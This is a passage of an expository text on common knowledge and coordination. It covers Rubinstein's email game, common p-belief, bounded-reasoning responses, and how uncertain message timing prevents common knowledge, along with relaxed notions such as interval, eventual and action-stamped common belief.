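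Suppose the enemy's weakness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a joint attack succeeds only if that weakness is above 0.1. Each general estimates it with an independent error that is equally likely to be anything from -0.01 to 0.01. A general whose estimate is 0.1 thinks that even a joint attack has only a 50% chance of success, so he holds back, as he would with any lower estimate.

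From there the doubt spreads as it did in Kajii and Morris's example with continuous signals. A general whose estimate is just above 0.1 is only about 50 percent sure of being joined, so he holds back too, and the boundary moves up. With M = 4, the boundary reaches the top of the scale after about 120 rounds of reasoning, and neither general attacks, whatever his estimate. Suppose the enemy's weakness is 0.9, well above what a joint attack needs to succeed. Both generals know that it would succeed, and each knows that the other knows, but neither attacks.

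The spread depends on M being above 1. If the loss from defeat were smaller than the gain from victory, a general who thought he had an even chance of being joined would attack, and the boundary would stay near 0.1. Economists use similar reasoning in global games to predict which of several equilibria people will play. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, points out that this reasoning takes infinitely many rounds, as it does in the email game, so doubts about the email game also bear on these predictions.

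### Is holding back really rational?

Rubinstein found his own result hard to believe. Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". Lederman uses "rational" loosely, to describe actions that make sense, which is an undemanding standard, and notes that many people in experiments choose the risky action after a few messages.

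Lederman doubts that we can fully explain such people's behavior by saying that they lose track and wrongly suppose they have common belief. He describes a general who knows exactly which levels of knowledge are missing and still concludes that, after three messages, any sensible colleague will attack, which seems a good reason for the general to attack too.

Lederman instead blames the assumption that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational. The proof that they can't attack depends on this assumption at every step. In step 2, the first general must believe that the second is rational. In step 3, the second must believe that the first is rational and that the first believes the second is rational. Lederman proves that rational generals may attack without common belief that they will, if they believe in each other's rationality only up to some finite level.

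His example for the email game has M = 2, a 1 in 10 chance of losing a message, and an enemy who is equally likely to be prepared or unprepared. The first general may be reckless, meaning that he attacks after sending one message even if he hears nothing back. This is irrational, since he expects to lose about 0.58 by attacking. Suppose the second general thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first is reckless, and that otherwise the first will attack only if he has received a confirmation. After receiving one message, the second general is about 79 percent sure that the first will attack, which is above the two thirds he needs for attacking to be rational. A careful first general who expects this can then rationally attack once he has received a confirmation. Even players who are certain of each other's rationality can attack after enough messages, as long as they are not certain of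 it at every further level.

An important weakness of this solution is that it needs a large doubt at some level. In the attack game with M = 4 and ε = 0.01, suppose it is common 0.4-belief that both generals are rational and that their rationality is independent of which messages get lost. A general who hears nothing then assigns a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.5025, or about 0.201, to the other being rational and not having received the last message. Given the earlier steps, such a colleague holds back, so the general is less than 80 percent sure of being joined and holds back too. The unravelling therefore still occurs when the generals are far from certain that they are both rational. To stop it, someone at some level has to think it about 60 percent likely that the other doesn't reason in this way.

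Lederman could answer that this doubt can lie many levels up in the generals' beliefs about each other's beliefs, where people hardly have settled opinions, rather than in what either general thinks of the other directly. He also denies that rationality requires certainty about other people's rationality, any more than it requires certainty about the laws of physics. On his view, common knowledge of rationality is a technical simplification, like treating planets as points, and the email game is a case where the simplification gives the wrong answer.

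### People who reason only a few steps

Strzalecki shows one way that large doubts of this kind could arise. In his model, each person can reason only a limited number of steps and believes that everyone else can reason fewer. A level-0 general attacks regardless of what he has seen. A level-1 general chooses his best response to a level-0 colleague, a level-2 general responds to some mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on.

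A second general at level 1 holds back if he has received nothing, because the enemy is probably prepared. If he has received a message, he attacks. Now take a first general at level 2 who has sent a message and heard nothing. A level-0 colleague will attack anyway, but a level-1 colleague will attack only if the message arrived. If the first general gives probability w to his colleague's being at level 1, he expects to be left alone with probability w/(2 − ε). With M = 4 he can accept at most 0.2, so he attacks if

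w ≤ (2 − ε)/5 = 0.398

This is the same calculation that gave the limit of about 0.4 for common belief in rationality. If w is higher, the first general holds back, and a level-3 second general faces a similar choice after receiving one message.

What people do at higher levels depends on their beliefs about others. If each thinks the other is exactly one level below him, a person at level k attacks once he has received more than about k/2 messages, so no single number of messages is enough for people at every level. Strzalecki's main result assumes instead that high-level people give enough weight to levels well below their own. Everyone then attacks after some fixed number of messages, however many steps they can reason. With M = 2, the result still holds if up to a third of the population can reason without limit and know what share of the population they make up. The unravelling therefore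 stops mainly because of people's beliefs about how far others reason, not because of their own limits.

The outcome depends heavily on how the level-0 general is assumed to behave. If he never attacks, nobody does. Strzalecki replies that this no-attack equilibrium also exists under common knowledge, and that the puzzle was why the attack equilibrium had vanished. He also shows that level-0 generals need not attack unconditionally and can instead wait for any fixed number of messages.

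People may also reason roughly about large numbers. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, shows that if players don't carry out every step of the induction, the game can have an equilibrium in which they use the messages and their payoffs change smoothly with ε. For example, suppose the second general treats "five or more messages received" as a single case. He attacks in that case, and the first general attacks if he has received at least five confirmations. A second general who has received five or more messages is 99 percent sure that his fifth confirmation arrived, so the plan is an equilibrium. Both generals attack about 81 percent of the time, the same as with a limit of ten messages.

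This solution still requires common belief about how people reason. If the first general suspects that the second is secretly counting, he can no longer assume that the second treats five messages like fifty. It is also unclear whether rough reasoning would prevail over time. Dulleck cites an evolutionary model by Binmore and Samuelson in which attending to messages lowers payoffs and attacking after enough messages is stable. But he also cites work by Schipper in which exact and rough reasoning can both be stable.

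### What remains of the email result

Dulleck credits Morris with distinguishing two responses to the puzzle. One is to keep the standard account of rational play and conclude that many levels of knowledge are not close to common knowledge. Common p-belief belongs to this approach. The other is to keep the intuition that many levels are close, and look for a model of limited reasoning consistent with it. The two responses are compatible if the standard account describes what careful reasoners would do and the models of limited reasoning describe what most people do.

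Morris has defended the usefulness of the email game. His *Faulty Communication* shows that the result survives with more realistic message timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once, so it is not just a product of instant replies between two machines. His *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge* argues that such puzzles also help to interpret evidence on how people coordinate under uncertainty, though they may seem remote from practical concerns.

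The assumption that confirmations are automatic is more doubtful. Someone who writes his own replies can stop after the first, or not ask for confirmation at all. *Faulty Communication* concludes only that the result "may be robust" when players decide whether to communicate.

A general who can choose the messaging arrangement doesn't have to work out how his colleague reasons. With a single message, the first general should attack if he is at least 81 percent sure that the second will act on it when it arrives. If they use endless confirmations and his first message goes unanswered, he should hold back if he thinks the second will attack only after receiving a message, even if he is certain that one message would be enough.

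## Why uncertain timing rules out exact common knowledge

Messages can fail to create common knowledge even if none ever gets lost. Halpern and Moses show that this happens when people are even slightly unsure how long a message takes.

Suppose Ann sends Bob a message that is certain to arrive, either at once or exactly one second later, and that this is common knowledge between them from the start. Bob doesn't know in advance when Ann will write, and her message has no timestamp. They have no shared clock, but each can measure the time since they sent or received a message. Let E be the event that Ann has sent the message.

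### Counting the levels

Bob knows E when the message arrives. Ann can't see it arrive, so she has to wait one second after sending it before she knows that he knows. For all Bob knows, she sent the message at the moment it reached him, so he has to wait one second after receiving it to be sure that her second is over. The message may take a full second to arrive, so Bob's wait may end as late as two seconds after Ann sent it. She has to wait until then to know that he knows that she knows that he knows. Each further round of "she knows that he knows" takes another second.

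| Level of knowledge of E | Begins, if the message arrived at once | Begins, if it arrived a second later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds after sending | 1 second after sending |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the possible extra delay is d instead of one second, level 2k begins k × d after Ann sends the message, so Ann and Bob have only finitely many levels after any finite time. With a d of one nanosecond, they gain two billion levels every second, but *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that they still never reach common knowledge. E becomes common knowledge only if d is exactly zero, and then it does so immediately.

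Following the chains of states gives the same answer. Suppose Ann sent the message at noon, it arrived at once, and it is now 12:00:03. Ann can't rule out that it arrived at 12:00:01. If it had, Bob couldn't rule out that she had also sent it at 12:00:01. If she had, she couldn't rule out that it arrived at 12:00:02, and so on. Every two steps move the sending time one second later. After six steps the sending time is the present moment, and two more steps lead to a state where Ann has not yet sent anything, so level 8 fails. If they wait longer, the chain takes more steps to reach such a state, but some level still fails.

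Fagin and colleagues argue that uncertain timing rules out common knowledge even when there are only finitely many levels to reach, so the obstacle is not that nobody could complete an endless list at a fixed pace. If each person can have only finitely many different pieces of information, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite level, and people can't reach that level either. For example, suppose Ann and Bob can each count seconds only up to 60, and after that know only that more than a minute has passed. By the same chain argument, they get as far as level 123 and then stay there however long they wait.

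### Why common knowledge must begin for everyone at once

Halpern and Moses also have a general argument that doesn't involve counting. As the public-event test showed, whenever E is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, and nobody can know this before it is true. So everyone's information must change at the same instant, when common knowledge begins. If Bob's information didn't change then, he would have known a moment earlier that E was common knowledge, when it wasn't yet.

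In the example, Ann's information changes when she sends the message, and Bob's changes when he receives it. Each can count the seconds afterwards, but there is no moment that both can be sure of recognizing at the same time, so common knowledge never begins.

Conversely, an event that everyone necessarily notices at the same time, such as the tick of a shared clock, is a public event and therefore common knowledge whenever it happens.

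In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) turn the argument into a short proof that compares two histories, or complete courses of events. A message now takes either one or two seconds, and Ann's and Bob's watches may show different times.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sends the message | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 |
| The message arrives | 12:00:01 | 12:00:02 |
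| Bob's watch | Correct | One second slow |
| Bob's watch when the message arrives | 12:00:01 | 12:00:01 |

Ann's watch is correct in both histories, and she can't tell them apart. Bob can't either, even though everything happens to him one second later in the second history.

Suppose that in the first history the content of the message becomes common knowledge at some moment, say 12:00:10. Ann then knows that it is common knowledge. She has the same information at 12:00:10 in the second history, so she knows it there too. But at 12:00:10 in the second history, Bob has only the information he had at 12:00:09 in the first, when the content was not yet common knowledge, so he doesn't know that it is. This is a contradiction, because if the content is common knowledge, both of them must know that it is. The same reasoning rules out every other moment.

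### Why replies don't help

Ann and Bob can't work out the timing by writing back and forth. Gonczarowski and Moses compare a history in which all of Ann's messages take one second and all of Bob's take two with a history in which these times are reversed. In both, if Bob replies immediately, Ann gets his reply three seconds after she writes. Bob experiences the same events in both, but one second later in the second, so the proof works as before. Asking Bob what his watch shows doesn't help, because his answer is either one or two seconds old when it reaches Ann, and she can't tell which.

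Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. Time moves in ticks, and two people each know how long their own clock has been running but not the true time. At every tick, each can send the other a message containing everything they have learned so far. The delay in each direction is at least one tick and stays the same throughout a history, but neither person knows it in advance. According to the theorem, if the two delays add up to more than two ticks, a fact that is not common knowledge at time 0 never becomes common knowledge.

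The proof proceeds one tick at a time. Suppose E is not common knowledge at tick t. Since the delays add up to more than two ticks, at least one of them, say the delay of messages to Ann, is longer than one tick. In a second history, messages to Ann take one tick less, messages to Bob take one tick more, and Bob's clock starts one tick later. Everything happens to Ann at the same time as before, and to Bob one tick later.

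1. At tick t + 1 of the imagined history, Bob has the information that he has at tick t of the actual one. E is not common knowledge at tick t of the actual history, so it is not common knowledge at tick t + 1 of the imagined one.
2. At tick t + 1, Ann has the same information in both histories. E is therefore not common knowledge at tick t + 1 of the actual history either.

Both steps use the fact that if someone in the group has the same information in two states, E is common knowledge in both or in neither.

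The condition on the round trip is needed because time is measured in whole ticks. If a round trip takes two ticks, each message must have taken one, the shortest possible delay, so anyone who learns the total also learns both delays. If it takes three, Ann and Bob may learn the total by noting times in their messages, but not which message took one tick and which took two. Gonczarowski and Moses say that the condition would be unnecessary in a model with no shortest delay. They also show that the result holds even when the total is common knowledge from the start. With a total of three ticks, the only uncertainty about timing can be which direction is slower, and this is enough to prevent new common knowledge.

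The difficulty can arise without any messages at all. In an example by Morris (1995), in *Co-operation and Timing*, each member of a group has a clock that starts at a random moment within the first second, and nobody can see anyone else's. A person knows that all the clocks have started once her own shows one second. She knows that everyone knows this only once hers shows two, because only then can she be sure that all the others show at least one. Level n requires every clock to show at least n seconds. "All the clocks have started" is true from the first second on, and everyone could have predicted it, but it never becomes common knowledge. (Common p-belief can fail here too, depending on p and the size of the group.)

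### Taking the result literally

Halpern and Moses prove a similar theorem for groups of any size. If there is any uncertainty about when each person starts and how long each message takes, a fact is common knowledge later only if it was common knowledge at the beginning. They argue that essentially all practical computer networks have such uncertainty, and that, strictly speaking, "even people cannot attain common knowledge of any new fact".

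This applies to the standard examples of common knowledge. The muddy children take in their father's words at slightly different moments, so his announcement never becomes common knowledge among them. The same is true of the announcement Ann and Bob heard in class. It was common knowledge in the five-state table only because the table left out when each of them heard it.

Gonczarowski and Moses add some modern cases. Internet delays fluctuate, so the new ideas people raise in a video call aren't common knowledge when the call ends. When two people look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal, their brains take a small and uncertain time to register it, so the deal isn't common knowledge either. Two friends who meet at a café never have common knowledge that they have met. For the same reason, announcing the rules of an auction to the bidders doesn't make the rules common knowledge,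 though economists often assume it does.

These failures seem unlikely to matter in practice. Gonczarowski and Moses observe that there seems to be no reason why people on a video call shouldn't soon act as if its opening words were common knowledge. They contrast this with the email game, where both common knowledge and the joint action it would support fail.

Fagin and colleagues trace part of the puzzle to how finely a model divides time. The father's announcement becomes common knowledge in a model that counts in minutes, because all the children hear it in the same minute, but not in a model that counts in milliseconds. Whether the coarse model is adequate depends on what we want to know. Suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process a remark, no child hears another's answer before giving her own, and the father waits for all the answers before he asks again.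 The children then give the same answers in both models, so the coarse one is adequate for predicting them. It would not be adequate if the children had to answer at exactly the same instant. A claim that a group has acquired common knowledge is therefore incomplete until we say how large a timing difference we are ignoring.

### What escapes the result

Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge, not the delay itself. If it were common knowledge that Ann's messages take exactly one second, E would be common knowledge one second after she sent hers. The same is true of a letter that always takes exactly a week, but not of a signal that takes either one or two nanoseconds. In Gonczarowski and Moses's model, finding out the delay in one direction is enough for the two people to attain common knowledge.

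A dated message also creates common knowledge if the two people share a clock. Suppose Ann writes "I am sending this at noon", and it is common knowledge that her messages arrive within a second. At 12:00:01, both can see the time and know that the message must have arrived. It then becomes common knowledge that Ann sent it, even if Bob received it at noon and Ann never finds out exactly when.

Common knowledge requires both the date and the shared clock. A shared clock alone would not have broken the chain that started at 12:00:03, because every possibility in that chain was a way things might be at 12:00:03. And if their watches may disagree, Bob learns from the date only what Ann's watch showed. Common knowledge also requires a latest possible arrival time. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages are certain to arrive but may take any length of time, they can't create common knowledge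 that people would have lacked without them.

A dated message can create common knowledge only if both people's clocks are exactly right and this is itself common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues note that when timing is uncertain, exchanging messages cannot reliably synchronize clocks perfectly. Dated messages therefore help only people who already have common knowledge of the time.

Facts that were common knowledge from the start remain so under uncertain timing, because Halpern and Moses's theorem rules out losing common knowledge as well as gaining it. These facts include anything that is true in every state of the model. In the first example, one such fact is that any message from Ann reaches Bob within a second.

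Halpern and Moses also count as common knowledge what people know as members of a community, such as the meaning of a red light among licensed drivers. Whether this holds depends on where the history begins. If it begins before the drivers learned what a red light means, the meaning is a new fact for them, and the proof applies to it as well.

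## Choosing an approximation that tolerates timing errors

Uncertain timing rules out new common knowledge, so people who rely on ordinary watches and networks need a weaker substitute. Some approximations survive an error of a few milliseconds because they drop the requirement that everyone know something at the same moment. Common p-belief still requires everyone to hold the belief at the same moment, and a nanosecond's uncertainty can prevent it for any p above 1/2.

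### Relaxing the moment of knowing

Halpern and Moses start from Barwise's definition, in which common knowledge of E is the largest event X such that everyone knows both E and X whenever X happens. They loosen "everyone knows" in three ways:

- For interval common knowledge, each person must know at some moment within a stretch of d seconds that includes the present.
- For eventual common knowledge, each person must know at some moment, which can be past, present or future.
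- For timestamped common knowledge, each person must know when her own clock shows a given time T.

Suppose again that Ann's message reaches Bob either at once or d seconds later. From the moment she sends it, Ann knows that she has, and Bob either knows too or will know within d seconds. So whenever it is true that Ann has sent the message, both of them know it within an interval of d seconds. The fact that she has sent it is therefore interval common knowledge as soon as she sends it, although it never becomes exact common knowledge. Halpern and Moses add that if d is one second, an interval of half a second is enough from half a second after sending.

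Fagin and colleagues match each notion with a form of coordination. If people never act more than d seconds apart, then whenever anyone acts, it is interval common knowledge that someone is acting. Conversely, people come to know that they have interval common knowledge within d seconds of each other, so they can each act when they know it. Two generals who only need to attack within d seconds of each other can therefore succeed. The first sends the message "attack" and attacks immediately, and the second attacks when it arrives. Eventual common knowledge corresponds in the same way to the weaker guarantee that if one person acts, the others act at some time.

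What people can achieve without a shared clock depends on their messages.

| Messages | New common knowledge | New interval common knowledge | New eventual common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the same known time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arrive within a known limit, but the exact time is uncertain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are certain to arrive, but with no limit on the time | No | No | Yes |
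| May get lost | No | No | No |

In the last case, the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. Halpern and Moses prove that if the generals would not attack without messages, any rules that guarantee this keep both in camp forever.

The last row has one exception, because a message failure can itself become interval common knowledge. Suppose Ann and Bob have perfectly synchronized clocks, and each sends "OK" every second as long as all the other's messages have arrived on time. If one of Ann's messages fails to arrive on time, Bob stops sending, and Ann notices a second later. So whenever a message has failed, both know it within a one-second interval. The theorem behind the last row covers only facts that would not become interval common knowledge if no messages arrived.

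With these notions, checking the levels one by one can give the wrong answer. Suppose that messengers can get lost but all arrive, each confirming that the previous one arrived. For every n, the generals reach level-n knowledge at some time. Every claim of the form "each will at some time know that each will at some time know ..." is therefore true from the start, but the generals never have eventual common knowledge. This is why Halpern and Moses define it by the largest event X rather than by the infinite list of levels.

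The relaxed notions are also safest for facts that stay true once they are true, such as "Ann has sent the message". A traffic light's color can change, so within a one-second interval around the change, each person can know at one moment that the light is red and at another that it isn't.

Timestamped common knowledge suits people whose clocks roughly agree. Suppose Ann's messages always arrive within one second, and her clock and Bob's differ by at most two seconds. She writes, "I am sending this at noon on my clock, and it will reach you by 12:00:03 on both our clocks." When Bob's clock shows 12:00:03, he has the message. When Ann's clock shows 12:00:03, she knows that Bob has the message or will have it by the time his clock shows 12:00:03. It is therefore timestamped common knowledge for 12:00:03 that Ann sent the message. If each acts when their own clock shows 12:00:03, they act at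 most two seconds apart.

Halpern and Moses show that timestamped common knowledge at T is ordinary common knowledge if the clocks always agree exactly. If the clocks differ by at most two seconds, it implies interval common knowledge with a two-second interval. If each clock is only guaranteed to show T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge. The clock can also measure progress instead of seconds. For example, participants in a procedure can use "the end of phase 2" as the reading, even if they finish that phase at different times.

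People can also act as if they had exact common knowledge. Halpern and Moses consider this consistent if nobody will ever observe anything that contradicts it. The muddy children, for example, never find out that they heard their father at slightly different moments. Acting this way is riskier if someone may act before everyone has the information. When the sites of a database record the same transaction at different times, their records briefly disagree, and a decision based on them during that period may go wrong.

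### Tying knowledge to what happens to each person

Gonczarowski and Moses argue that common knowledge should never have required simultaneity in the first place. Their definition attaches each person's knowledge to a local event, meaning something that she can recognize when it happens to her. In Ann and Bob's case, these events are her sending the message and his receiving it. A fact is common knowledge between Ann as she sends and Bob as he receives if

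1. both events happen at some time,
2. Ann knows the fact when she sends, and Bob knows it when he receives, and
3. each of them also knows, at that moment, that conditions 1 and 2 hold, that the other knows this at his or her own moment, and so on without end.

If nothing changes over time, this definition is equivalent to the usual one. If information does change, there may be no single moment at which the fact becomes common knowledge. The property then belongs to the whole course of events, in which each person has the knowledge at her own time. The definition implies eventual common knowledge and also specifies when each person has it.

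Gonczarowski and Moses's main test is whether two events co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does, though perhaps at different times. Suppose that Ann sends the message only if E is true. Then E is common knowledge between Ann as she sends it and Bob as he receives it, whenever she sends it, if and only if sending and receiving co-occur. Delivery has to be certain, but how long it takes doesn't matter. In their example, a carrier pigeon always arrives but takes between seven and eight hours, and the note it carries is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the pigeon and the recipient as it lands.

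The cases that uncertain timing seemed to rule out now count as common knowledge again. Friends who meet at a café have common knowledge of their meeting, which each acquires on seeing the other. If every bidder in an auction is certain to hear the rules, the rules become common knowledge among the bidders as each one hears them.

Gonczarowski and Moses illustrate the use of such knowledge with two generals who want to attack at sundown and each need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, the first learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, though both can recognize noon and sundown. By the usual definition, the news does not become common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But there is an equilibrium in which the first general starts preparing when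 he sends the emissary, and the second starts when the emissary arrives. The new definition allows them to start preparing at different times, but the attack must still be simultaneous, which they can manage because both see the sun go down.

Under this definition, the generals in the email game still lack common knowledge that the enemy is unprepared. The first general can send a message that never arrives, so sending and receiving don't always happen together. Choosing other events doesn't help. In the chain example, a local event for a general is a collection of his cells. If a local event for the first general always happened together with one for the second, the two would consist of the same states and form a public event. The only public event that can happen in that example includes the state where the enemy is prepared. This counts in favor of the definition, because the email game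 has no joint attack for common knowledge to explain.

### Beliefs at the moment of acting

In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) independently propose a similar idea that focuses on actions. In their main story, General Y finds an enemy too strong for her forces alone. She has to move on, but she knows General Z will arrive at noon the next day, so she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, a false report convinces her that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

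The two generals surely defeated the enemy together. But Z knew nothing of the enemy until noon, and from 11:30 on, Y thought that Z would never come, so they never had common belief in their plan at any one time. Philosophers and computer scientists had widely held that joint action requires such a belief. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that it depends instead on what each person believes while doing her part. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack, and when Z attacked, he believed that Y had set them. Each also believed that the other held the right beliefs when acting, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern call this *action-stamped* common belief.

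The distinction could matter to a rescue team. In another of the paper's examples, rescuers enter a collapsed building and reinforce part of the roof so that a robot can remove it, which makes it more dangerous for them to leave without the robot. They expect it in two or three hours, but it takes eight. By then they may have given up hope, so there is no common belief in the plan. A robot that waited for common belief would not start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. Under the action-stamped condition, the robot can start because the rescuers believed in the plan when they did their part.

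Friedenberg and Halpern prove that action-stamped common belief is "in a sense" necessary and sufficient for joint behavior. They mean behavior in which everyone who acts believes, when acting, that all group members will do what they are supposed to do. This excludes two bank robbers who each disable half of the alarms without knowing about the other. The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because if everyone who acts believes a fact in every situation that the model allows, all the higher levels of belief follow, whatever the fact is. To use the notion, one therefore has to check only the first level, but in all possible situations.

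Unlike Gonczarowski and Moses's notion, action-stamped common belief doesn't require anyone to act. Under the single-message plan for the attack game, everyone who attacks knows that the enemy is unprepared, so the generals have action-stamped common belief that it is unprepared. This holds even when the message gets lost and the first general attacks alone. It also holds when the enemy is prepared, since nobody attacks and so nobody has to believe anything. To be sure that neither attacks alone, the generals need action-stamped common belief that *both* will attack. They don't have it, because the first general knows that his message may get lost.

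### How uncertain delay limits common p-belief

Common p-belief allows for doubt, but everyone must hold the required beliefs at the same moment. To see how uncertain timing affects common p-belief, suppose Ann's message arrives at once with probability 1 − η and d seconds late with probability η. As before, Ann can measure only the time since she sent it, and Bob only the time since he received it. Until Bob receives it, he thinks it unlikely that Ann has sent anything.

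Whenever the event "the message has arrived" occurs, Bob knows it. Ann gives it a probability of 1 − η during the first d seconds after sending, and is certain of it afterwards. The event is therefore an evident (1 − η)-belief event, and "sent" is common (1 − η)-belief from the moment the message arrives. If one message in a hundred is late, Ann and Bob then have common 0.99-belief that the message was sent, even if a late message takes an extra week.

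Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the message is late, and let p be above 1/2. The deletion procedure works as before, except that it deletes moments as well as states. It starts by keeping only the moments when Bob has the message.

1. During the first d seconds after sending, Ann thinks it only 50 percent likely that Bob has the message. These moments are no longer candidates.
2. During the first d seconds after receiving it, Bob thinks it 50 percent likely that it came at once. In that case, Ann is still in her first d seconds, so his first d seconds go too.
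3. Between d and 2d seconds after sending, Ann thinks it 50 percent likely that the message was late. In that case, Bob is still in his first d seconds, so these moments go as well.

Every two steps remove another d seconds, without end, so "Sent" is never common p-belief for any p above 1/2, however short d is. If d is one nanosecond, Ann and Bob have more than seven trillion levels of knowledge after an hour, but still don't have common 0.51-belief.

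If the message is usually late, common belief can be high again. Suppose η is 0.99. Ann knows when d seconds have passed since she sent the message, and once Bob receives it, he is at least 99 percent sure that d seconds have passed. "At least d seconds have passed since Ann sent the message" is therefore an evident 0.99-belief event. In general, the highest p that Ann and Bob can reach is the larger of η and 1 − η.

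| Probability that the message is late | Extra delay | Highest p for common p-belief | Begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One week | 0.99 | When the message arrives |
| 0.20 | One minute | 0.80 | When the message arrives |
| 0.50 | One nanosecond | 0.50 | When the message arrives |
| 0.99 | One week | 0.99 | One week after sending |

So what matters is how predictable the delay is, and not how long. But the delay has to be predictable to the exact instant. Suppose that it can take any value between 1 and 1.000001 seconds, and that no single value has a positive probability. If common p-belief were possible, there would be an earliest time x after sending at which Ann could take part in it, and an earliest time y after receiving at which Bob could. At time x, Ann must be at least p sure that Bob has reached y, which requires

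P(delay ≤ x − y) ≥ p

At time y, Bob must be at least p sure that Ann has reached x, which requires

P(delay ≥ x − y) ≥ p

The two probabilities add up to 1, so p cannot be above 1/2. The "on time" messages in the table avoid this limit only because they all take exactly the same time to arrive.

Strictly speaking, ordinary messages without dates or shared clocks can't produce common knowledge of new facts, or even strong common p-belief about them, unless the model measures time too coarsely to show variation in when the messages arrive.

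### Clocks that start at slightly different times

Morris finds the same limit in larger groups. In his example, each person has a clock that starts at a random moment within a short interval, and "all the clocks have started" is never common p-belief for any p above 1/N, where N is the number of people. The starting times are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, so each person thinks there is a 1/N chance that her clock started last.

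Morris turns this into a game. Each person decides, at every reading of her own clock, whether to work. Each worker loses c per second, but also gains k per second while everyone is working. Nobody can see what the others are doing, so working is worthwhile only for someone who believes with probability at least c/k that all the others are working.

Suppose that people work at some point, and take the earliest clock reading at which anyone starts. When a person's clock shows that reading, the others can all be working only if their clocks have reached it too, so hers must be the slowest. The probability of this is 1/N. If c/k is greater than 1/N, she waits a little longer, which contradicts the assumption that this was the earliest starting time, so nobody ever works. If c/k is at most 1/N, there is an equilibrium in which each person works from the moment her clock starts. Ten people therefore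 need a benefit at least ten times the cost, whether their clocks differ by up to an hour or up to a microsecond. With perfectly synchronized clocks, they could all work whenever the benefit exceeded the cost.

Morris is not convinced that people in this setting could just agree to act as if they had common knowledge after waiting for a while, because however long they wait, each person still gives probability 1/N to being the last to start. He takes the result to mean that people who manage to coordinate do so largely by responding to what they see others do. In a more realistic version, the work becomes worthwhile at a random time, and each person hears about it shortly afterwards. If they can also see the actual time, they may be able to start together at a fixed hour and ignore the messages. In a later paper, *Coordination, timing and common knowledge* (2014), Morris describes the role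 of such timing problems as closely analogous to that of imperfect information in games where everyone moves at once.

### Generals who earn their payoffs by the second

Morris and Shin give an example that separates the effect of timing on beliefs from its effect on battles. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends one message, which is equally likely to arrive immediately or d seconds later. The generals have no shared clock. Each gains 1 for every second both attack and loses M for every second he attacks alone.

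If the generals follow orders, the first attacks as soon as he sends the message and the second as soon as he receives it, so their attacks start at most d seconds apart. Interval common knowledge supports this plan.

Now suppose that M = 4 and they decide for themselves when to attack. The first plans to attack x seconds after sending the message, and the second y seconds after receiving it.

- When y seconds have passed since the first general sent the message, he thinks it 50 percent likely that the second has started. At those odds he would lose 1.5 per second on average by attacking, so he waits another d seconds, until he is certain. Therefore x = y + d.
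- When x − d seconds have passed since the second general received the message, he thinks it 50 percent likely that the first has started. He also waits another d seconds, until x. Therefore y = x.

Both equations can't be true, so the only equilibrium is one in which neither ever attacks.

Whether and when the generals attack depends on η, the probability that the message is late, as the calculation of common p-belief suggests. If 1 − η is at least 0.8, the first general is willing to attack immediately, and the second can attack when the message arrives, knowing that the first has already started. If η is at least 0.8, the first can wait d seconds before attacking, and the second will be sure enough when the message arrives that the first has started. If η is between 0.2 and 0.8, they never attack. The payoff threshold of M/(M + 1) applies to timing in the same way as to lost messages.

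As on Main Street, though, the collapse may come from very small gains. Suppose that d is one second, the coin flip determines the delay, and the attack ends an hour after the first general sends the message. The first general expects to gain 3,597.5 in total if he attacks immediately, and he gains 3,599 if he waits one second, which is only about 0.04 percent more. The second general has no reason to deviate from the original plan. Generals who ignored gains this small could fight for the whole hour. The argument against attacking is therefore convincing only if people respond to such gains, or if fighting alone even briefly would be disastrous.

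### When a date on the message helps

So far, people have learned the news only through messages. Messages can also do harm when people would have reached common p-belief without them. *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010) studies two people who learn the same fact separately. Suppose Bob knows from the start whether a road is open, Ann will find out on some random day, and both always know the date. If they never communicate, Bob becomes more and more confident that Ann has found out, and nothing that happens to either of them can raise new doubts. For any p below 1, the fact very probably becomes common p-belief if they wait long enough.

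Now suppose that Ann sends Bob an undated message when she finds out, and that it takes either one or two days to arrive, with equal probability. For some p below 1, the state of the road never becomes common p-belief.

The reason is a chain of later and later dates, like the chain of seconds that ruled out common knowledge. It leads to the present day, when Ann may not yet have found out. The probability of each step stays above some fixed level, so waiting doesn't remove the doubt. Here too, a shared calendar doesn't break the chain unless the message is also dated. Two days after Ann sends a dated message, both know that Bob has it.

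The harm also depends on what Bob concludes from silence. Suppose that each day Ann has a 10 percent chance of finding out, if she hasn't already, and a message on its way has a 50 percent chance of arriving. After a long silence, Bob believes with a probability of only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 that Ann has found out, because he would probably have heard if she had. Undated messages then prevent strong common belief. If messages arrive more slowly than Ann learns, Bob eventually attributes the silence to the post and becomes almost certain that she knows. Messages that may get lost forever are harmless for the same reason. So in this setting, unlike in the email game, a less reliable post can be better for common belief. Steiner and Stewart stress that the *expectation* of a message causes the harm, whether or not Ann has sent one.

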